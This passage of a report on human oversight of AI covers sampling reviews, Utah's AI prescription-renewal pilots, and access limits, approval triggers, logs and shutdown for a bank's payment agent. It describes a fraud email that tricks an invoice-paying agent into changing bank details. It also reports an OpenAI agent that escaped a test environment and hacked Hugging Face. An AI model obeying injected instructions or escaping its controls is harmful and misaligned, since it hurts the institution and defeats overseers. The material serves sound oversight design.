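The method saves so much work because the number of responses officials need to read hardly depends on the total. Officials reported taking an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, so 120 would take a little over three hours. At the same pace, reading all 25,600 responses to a typical question in the driving test consultation would take nearly 700 hours.

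The department describes its approach as Bayesian updating, which means starting with an estimate and revising it as evidence arrives. The calculator supplies the starting number. If officials then find themes that CAT missed, they keep reading until new responses add no more. They use judgment rather than a formula to decide when to stop.

The result is sensitive to the 5% assumption. A theme in 1% of responses has a 30% chance of not appearing among the 120. The calculation also assumes that officials recognise every theme that appears. If they notice each occurrence only 60% of the time, perhaps because CAT's list has shaped what they look for, the chance of missing at least one of the 15 rises from 3% to about 32%. Having someone read part of the sample before seeing the list could help prevent this and would take little extra work.

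### Better review, narrower use or a better system?

Better review has to compete with other ways of reducing errors. Suppose the bank's assistant writes 10,000 summaries a month, 500 of them wrong, and handlers spend two minutes on each and catch 60% of the errors. The bank is considering three changes:

| Option | Extra staff time | Wrong summaries left each month |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 200 |
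| Add a second reader, raising the catch rate to 75% | 333 hours a month | 125 |
| Have staff write the 1,000 hardest summaries | 100 hours a month | 120 |
| Improve the assistant, halving its errors | 150 hours once | 100 |

(These figures are invented. The third option assumes that the hardest letters cause half the errors, that writing a summary takes eight minutes, and that staff get 2% of theirs wrong.)

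If errors become rarer and handlers' catch rate drops to 40%, the second reader, which looks like the worst choice, would leave fewer wrong summaries than narrowing the use (170) or improving the assistant (150). The bank should therefore keep planting errors after it improves the system, to check whether its handlers are still paying attention.

The Financial Stability Board says that closer oversight and narrower use may in many cases be needed only until the institution fixes the underlying problem. Review can also take up the time that the system was meant to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that the drafts didn't consistently save time. If checking a draft carefully takes as long as writing the reply, a hospital may be better off dropping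 the drafts than rushing the checks.

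## When can supervision be relaxed?

Once reviewers have found few problems for a few months, an institution will want to check less. Utah has written into contracts when this can happen. One covers an AI system that has handled prescription renewal requests since January 2026, and it sets out when physicians stop approving each renewal and start checking a sample.

### Three prescribing pilots

In 2024 the Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product. Doctronic, a health technology start-up, used this to test an AI system that handles prescription renewals. A patient renewing a prescription proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. Software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks about side effects,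 other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The system covers about 190 common drugs and can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to approve every renewal for "the first 250 patients processed through the system". Although it is called a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives a figure of 250 patients in all, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 renewals in each class of drug. The contract lists drugs in at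 least nine classes, so that would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians must review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second stage, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. Unless the state has amended the agreement in writing, physicians must review all 1,000.

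Two later pilots have similar stages. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's AI goes further by writing first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Utah's approval of Nolla became public on 5 October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| Pilot | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
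|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

Nolla's lower numbers are defensible because the wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong heart drug. But its AI has to diagnose the patient's skin condition, while Doctronic's starts from a drug that a clinician has already chosen.

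The agreements also differ on what counts as passing. Legion can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, and the second only if they agree more than 99% of the time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them.

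Legion's first pass mark is fairly demanding, allowing at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99% about an 89% chance.

### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which raised the share of recommended renewals approved by either physician to 97%.

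Doctronic would fail Legion's 98% standard on either figure, although the two pilots may define agreement differently. Both figures are also below the 99.2% that Doctronic cited when it applied to join the program. That number is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, and results from one use may not carry over to another.

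None of the published accounts gives the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. The second physician would have reviewed about 16 cases and approved 11, too few to show much about any one kind of drug.

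Physicians thought 31% of the cases the AI passed to them for clinical reasons didn't need a physician. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

If tuning released exactly those cases, the share the AI recommends for renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice, it would probably also release some cases that did need a physician.

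About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a physician, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

But physicians had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians and is weak evidence of what would happen without the physicians. The same is true of the red-team test. Outside testers found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deceiving the system, but the office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to ordinary users and that firm blocks prevented access to controlled substances. A physician's approval is another barrier against deception, so the state should have the testers test the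 system again before removing it.

### A second opinion on objections only

The rise from 91% to 97% may look like evidence that the AI was better than the first review suggested. It came from a procedure that could only raise the figure. If the first physician agrees with a share $a$ of the renewals, and the second physician approves a share $q$ of the rest, the combined figure is

$$a + (1-a)q = 0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.67 \approx 0.97$$

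This can't be lower than $a$, however bad the AI is. A second physician who approved cases by tossing a coin would have raised it to 95.5%.

The procedure also can't find renewals that the first physician wrongly approved, because nobody reviews them again. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals and 40 are wrong. The first physician objects to 90, including 20 of the 40. The second physician approves 60 of those 90, including five of the wrong ones. The published figures would be 91% and 97%, as in Utah, and 25 wrong renewals would have gone to pharmacies. The figures would be the same if all 1,000 renewals had been right and the physicians had merely been cautious.

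To tell these cases apart, the second physician has to read some of the approved renewals too. If 20 of the first physician's 910 approvals are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. The second physician should see the sampled renewals mixed in with the objections, without knowing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's decision.

The State of Utah told the medical licensing board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the state's slides, *Healthcare AI*. As with the consultation tools, this agreement means little unless the physicians made their decisions without seeing the AI's recommendation.

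The physicians and the AI can make the same mistake even when they decide separately, because the physicians judged each renewal from information that the AI had collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 that a pharmacy record may lack information such as recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If a patient forgets to mention that her hospital stopped her blood pressure pills last month, the AI and both physicians could agree on a renewal that harms her. Checking a sample of renewals against patients' full medical records would expose such errors.

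The office considered making access to those records a condition of renewal, but decided to have Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free video appointment, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. That is a reasonable way to keep the service open to people who need it, but it makes errors harder to measure. Nobody can check renewals in the same way for patients who decline, and those patients may differ from the others.

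### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes rare errors will often get through 250 cases without one. The usual way to express this is to find the highest error rate $p$ at which a run of $n$ clean cases would still have a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

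The approximation is known as the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives 1.2%.

| Cases with no serious error | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 10,000 renewals a month, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors a month. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 clean cases are too few to establish that. For good evidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 70 years to collect at 250 every seven months.

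These limits assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the 250 clean cases count as only 125, and the limit rises to 2.4%. Physicians may notice fewer than half, since in experiments they missed most of the errors planted in clinical notes.

The limits also assume that future cases will resemble those reviewed. With about 190 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. If one patient in 50 wants a blood thinner, the first stage includes about five such patients. Five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, so the state would know almost nothing about how well the AI handles blood thinners. Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class would have been better.

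It also matters whether the count is of patients or renewals. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription. Renewals for one patient share a medical history, so the state learns less from them than from renewals for different people.

A fairly safe system makes few serious errors, so waiting for them is a slow way to learn about it. Less serious mistakes, such as failing to ask about a new medicine, are more common and reveal problems sooner. Physicians could count these from the start, but a low count would not prove that serious errors are equally rare.

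### What a sample can miss

In the last stage, physicians might read 10% of the renewals. If ten renewals in a month are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The agreement also allows a sample of 5%, which lowers the chance of finding at least one of the ten errors to 40%. The chance is also 40% if physicians read 10% but recognise only half the errors they see. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read about 26%.

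On average, a 10% sample contains one of the ten wrong renewals, and reviewing it doesn't protect the other nine patients. Even the patient whose renewal is reviewed may already have taken the drug. With monthly reviews, someone who received a 30-day supply could finish it before a physician looked at her case. Nolla's weekly sample shortens this delay.

A sample is mainly a way to estimate how often errors occur, so a company must also act on the errors it finds. If a physician discovers that the AI renewed a drug despite a dangerous interaction, staff should search all the renewals, including those outside the sample, for patients taking the same two drugs. This is possible under the Doctronic agreement because every decision is logged.

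Physicians can also read more of the cases where mistakes matter most. Reading every renewal for a blood thinner and 5% of those for antihistamines would use their time better than reading 10% of everything. They should still choose some cases at random from all renewals, because the worst errors may be in a group that nobody thought was risky.

### The dispute with the medical licensing board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a physician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on poor treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had told them about the pilot only after it began. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly argued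 in May that it isn't safe to treat renewals as low-risk administrative work.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but a weaker one to the board's main worry about AI renewing drugs without a physician's judgment, because it relies on physician review that the later stages remove. The agreement also sets no figures for the benchmarks, so it is unclear what would count as missing them.

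Some of the board's concerns did lead to changes. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that Doctronic screen patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots for signs of bleeding before each refill, and that a physician see them after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These are sensible precautions, but they are hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's statement that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

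The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability matters more as supervision is relaxed, because no physician has approved an automatic renewal that harms a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, sets a stronger rule. It forbids Nolla from excluding liability in its terms for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs.

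According to its slides for the board, the state has since removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation, which critics had found missing in March. It does not appear to have published any results. State officials and the board now have a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In the latest published account, from about August 2026, the pilot was still in its first stage, with physicians approving every renewal. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it by up to a year. Seven months in the first stage suggests that the state wasn't hurrying, but a deadline gives a company a reason to press for the next stage before there is enough evidence to support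 it.

### What a sound rule needs

A rule for relaxing supervision should start with the rate of serious error that the institution would accept, chosen before the results arrive. That rate should not be zero, because physicians make mistakes too and making prescription renewals harder to get can harm patients. The AI office points out that clinics often approve renewals in batches with little review of each one. It also cites an estimate that people not taking their medication leads to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

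The fairest standard would be the error rate of ordinary renewals, but the state would have to measure it. It could give independent physicians a random mix of AI and clinic renewals to grade, with the full medical records, without telling them which renewals the AI made.

The acceptable error rate then determines how many cases must be reviewed. If the state would accept one serious error in 1,000 renewals of a blood thinner, it needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error for that group of drugs. For an antihistamine, where it might accept one in 100, it needs about 300. Supervision could therefore end much sooner for some drugs than for others. At three minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 150 hours, which is feasible for a company that plans to renew prescriptions for a whole state. One serious error shouldn't automatically restart the count, but it raises the number required, to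 about 4,700 for the blood thinner.

The cases should all come from the same version of the system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. If the vendor changes the model, adds drugs or loosens the threshold for approval, the affected renewals should go back to an earlier stage. Doctronic hopes to add drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and years of antihistamine renewals without errors would not justify renewing the new drugs automatically.

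Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its AI in the first five months, and the company saves money when reviews end, so it should not be the only one evaluating the system. An independent group could grade a random sample of the same cases and plant some wrong recommendations to measure how many the physicians catch. The state, or someone else with no stake in the outcome, should then decide whether the system moves to the next stage.

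The rule also needs a trigger for restoring supervision. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement does not specify a result that would require physicians to approve renewals again. Without a specified trigger, officials would have to debate whether each bad month justified restoring supervision while renewals continued.

As an invented example, suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review a random 200. In the previous stage, they judged 1% of renewals to be wrong, so they expect about two wrong renewals in each sample. The state could require physicians to resume approving every renewal whenever a sample contains five or more wrong ones. If the true rate stayed at 1%, there would be a false alarm about once every year and a half. If it rose to 3%, this rule would detect the change within two months about 92% of the time.

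In the meantime, 60 wrong renewals would go out each month and physicians would see about six of them. A false alarm leads only to some weeks of extra reviews, so the state has good reason to set the trigger low. A serious injury or a pharmacist's report of a dangerous renewal should restore approval the same day, at least for the drug concerned. A sudden rise in the share of cases the AI approves, which can be detected without reading any cases, should also prompt a check.

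Once approval resumes, it should continue until the company has found the cause and collected a new run of clean cases. If approval ended after a fixed period, such as a month, the system could return to automatic renewals with the same fault.

Restoring full review depends on having physicians available. Reviewing 2,000 renewals a month at three minutes each takes 100 hours, while reviewing 200 takes ten. A company that has cut its reviewing staff to match the smaller workload can't restore full review when the trigger requires it. The contract should therefore require the company either to keep enough physicians on call or to stop accepting renewals and send patients back to their usual clinics until it has enough.

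## How is a system supervised when it acts by itself?

Utah's physicians can judge a renewal by reading one recommendation and the patient's answers. But an agent may take dozens of steps before it reports anything. Some of those steps move money or change records, so harm may already have happened by the time anyone reads the final output.

Suppose the bank has an agent that pays its suppliers. It reads each invoice that arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details, sends the payment and adds a line to a daily report. One morning it reads an email, supposedly from the bank's cleaning company, saying the company has changed its bank account. The agent updates the supplier's record, pays the attached invoice and reports "Cleaning, March: £4,800 paid." The supplier, month and amount are correct, but the email came from a fraudster,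 who now has the money. The harmful step was the change of bank details, which the report doesn't mention.

Reading every step would expose this, but there are too many. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and takes 25 steps for each, it takes 50,000 steps a month. At 30 seconds per step, staff would need about 417 hours a month to read them, compared with 17 hours for the 2,000 lines of the report. (All the figures for this agent are invented.) Most steps are as harmless as opening a purchase order, so a reader would probably stop paying attention long before reaching the change of bank details. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which steps the agent may take freely, which need a person's approval and which it must never take.

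### Access and forbidden actions

Least access means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The payment agent needs to read invoices, orders, delivery records and the supplier list, but not to edit bank details. Without that permission, the fraudster's email could still fool the agent, but the agent could only pass the request to a clerk, who would phone the cleaning company on the number already on file. Accountants have long divided work this way so that no employee can both set up a supplier and pay it. The agent doesn't need to send money either, because it can propose a payment for separate software to check and send.

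Narrow access takes up some staff time. If 30 suppliers a month really change their bank details and each call takes ten minutes, clerks spend five hours a month on the calls. The bank should also consider permissions together. An agent that can read every supplier's contract and send emails outside the bank could reveal one supplier's prices to another, although neither permission looks dangerous alone.

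An agent should be unable to take some actions, whoever asks for them, such as deleting payment records or changing its own permissions, limits or monitoring. Listing what the agent may do and refusing everything else is safer than listing what it may not do, because nobody will think of every bad action. Actions are easier to control than text, such as a summary, which can be wrong in too many ways to list. Ordinary software can check a payment's payee, account, amount and date.

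### Approvals and spending limits

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in its final guidance of October 2026, advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. For the payment agent, the triggers might be:

- a payment of more than £10,000
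- the first payment to a supplier, or the first since its bank details changed
- an invoice more than 2% above its purchase order

If these triggers stop 120 of the 2,000 payments and each check takes five minutes, approvals take ten hours a month. The approver should see the invoice, the order, the bank details and the reason the software stopped the payment. Each approval should cover one exact payment and lapse if the agent changes anything afterwards, so that the agent can't send £48,000 when a manager approved £4,800.

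If a supplier asks for a £19,000 invoice to be split into two equal instalments, neither payment reaches the £10,000 trigger for approval. The software should therefore apply the trigger to the total paid to each supplier over, say, a month.

Daily spending limits are a rather blunt control. If the average invoice is £3,000, the bank pays suppliers £6 million a month, or nearly £290,000 per working day. The limit has to be higher than spending on the busiest normal day, perhaps £400,000, so it wouldn't stop a £100,000 mistake on a quiet day. Limits tied to purchase orders are much tighter. If £4,800 remains on the cleaning company's order, the software can refuse to pay more than that. This also stops the agent from paying the same invoice twice.

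### Identity, logs and shutdown

The agent needs its own identity in the bank's systems. If it signs in as one of the clerks, the log will attribute its payments to that clerk, and the bank can't suspend the agent without locking out the clerk. If the agent has its own identity, the log can show which version of it acted, on whose instruction, what it opened and who approved the payment. Ordinary software should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it. The log should include refused attempts, because an agent that keeps trying to open the payroll system has a fault even if it never gets in.

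Monitoring software can read every entry in the log and pause the agent if, for example, the agent proposes 40 payments in ten minutes or three suppliers suddenly share a bank account. A pause protects the money only if it comes before the payment leaves the bank, so the bank could release the agent's payments in two batches a day instead of instantly. That would give the software and staff a few hours to stop a bad payment. Suppliers who normally wait 30 days for their money wouldn't notice the delay.

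To shut the agent down, the bank should withdraw its access, because a message telling it to stop works only if the agent follows it. Staff also have to deal with unfinished work. If the payment software has sent a payment the agent proposed but nobody has recorded it yet, a clerk who takes over might pay the invoice again. Giving each invoice one fixed payment reference lets the software reject the duplicate.

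### Singapore's frameworks and the FSB's advice

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published a framework for AI agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations in any sector. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The framework advises organisations to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls and prepare users. An update on 20 May added best practices and case studies, covering systems of several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

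Conventus Law explains that the January version separates two kinds of user. People who deal with an agent from outside, like the bank's suppliers, should know the agent's limits and be able to reach a person. People who use an agent in their own work, like the bank's accounts staff, mainly need training.

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal for the financial sector that it developed with banks and financial technology companies. SAFR focuses on the moment before an agent acts. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework covers what an agent is authorised to do, how a system assesses each proposed action before carrying it out, and what records the system keeps for review and repair. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions SAFR is meant for.

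| | Singapore's general framework | SAFR | FSB's final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026, updated in May | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Audience | Any organisation | Financial institutions | Financial institutions |
| Scope | The whole deployment of an agent | Each action an agent proposes | All AI, with specific advice on agents |
| Binding? | No | No | No |

SAFR's approach seems to conflict with the FSB's. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR relies on real-time safeguards because agents work at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", while the FSB wants more human oversight where the risk is higher. Which approach a bank should follow depends mostly on whether the action can wait. A payment agent can have both automatic checks and human approval, because an invoice can wait an hour for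 a manager. Trading orders often can't wait, so the people supervising a trading agent have to do most of their work beforehand by setting its limits.

The FSB dropped a recommendation from its June draft that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead in the final text that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change is sensible because a clerk told to clear the backlog by Friday knows that she still has to check the invoices, but an agent may not. The comparison is still somewhat useful, since separate duties and individual logins work for both employees and agents.

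SAFR is probably the most useful of the three for designing the payment software, though it isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation. The general framework is better for deciding whether the bank should have a payment agent at all.

### How people respond to approval requests

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are most common. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. An approval rate can't show whether people read what they approved, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But users answer about 14 requests for each one they refuse, and so many interruptions are likely to teach them to click without reading.

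Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what users do as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

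Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of close supervision. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

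The study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step is harder when there are many.

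Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An institution that required human approval only for irreversible actions would therefore need a person to review about one action in 125. The share may be higher in banking, because about half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the 93% approval rate supports its argument. Anthropic would rather make sure that people can step in when it matters, which suits programming better than payments. Developers can test code before releasing it, but a manager who interrupts the payment agent after an instant transfer is too late to stop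 the payment. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and an agent could pay many invoices in that time.

### Twice the output, less review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how human review changes when AI increases the amount of work. They followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output, which the company measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), rose from an average of 21.2 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and He and colleagues could not determine how much of it came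 from AI.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. Review changed a great deal, however:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

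Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. Comments on the others may have fallen because reviewers had less time for everything, or because some of those changes involved AI that left no trace.

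The missing reviews may have done harm that the steady revert rate doesn't show. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. They don't revert it if they repair the fault with another change, if nobody has found the fault yet, or if the code works but will be hard to maintain. Less review could even lower the rate, because fewer people are looking for faults.

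He and colleagues therefore also checked whether developers followed AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. They found no sign of this, but couldn't match particular fixes to particular changes. They seem right to conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and that they can't rule out slower or hidden problems.

The bank would have the same problem if it judged its payment agent by the number of payments that staff later reversed. A supplier who gets £4,800 twice may not mention it, and the real cleaning company might wait a month before asking for its money. The bank would get a better measure by having someone check a random sample of completed payments against the invoice, the delivery record and bank details confirmed by phone.

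### Enforcing permissions outside the model

The bank could write "never pay an account that isn't on the approved list" in the payment agent's instructions. But this is only text in the model's input, which makes a forbidden payment less likely without preventing it. Suppose 30 emails a month ask the agent to pay an unlisted account, and it refuses 99% of the time. Over a year it would send three or four such payments, and the chance of at least one is

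$$1 - 0.99^{360} \approx 97\%$$

If the payment software compares every account with the list, it will refuse all 360, whatever the agent concludes from the emails. The instruction still helps because it reduces the number of refused attempts staff have to investigate. It also helps, for the same reason, when an agent asks if it is unsure. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But the bank can't rely on an agent to ask at the right moment, so the bank's limits have to hold even when the agent is confident and wrong.

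Controls outside the model can fail too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune. Permissions also don't stop an agent from doing harm with actions it is allowed to take, such as paying a false £900 invoice that matches a false order, so the bank still needs people to check a sample of the payments. Before launch, and again whenever engineers change the payment software, staff should use the agent's own login to attempt each forbidden action on a test copy of the system.
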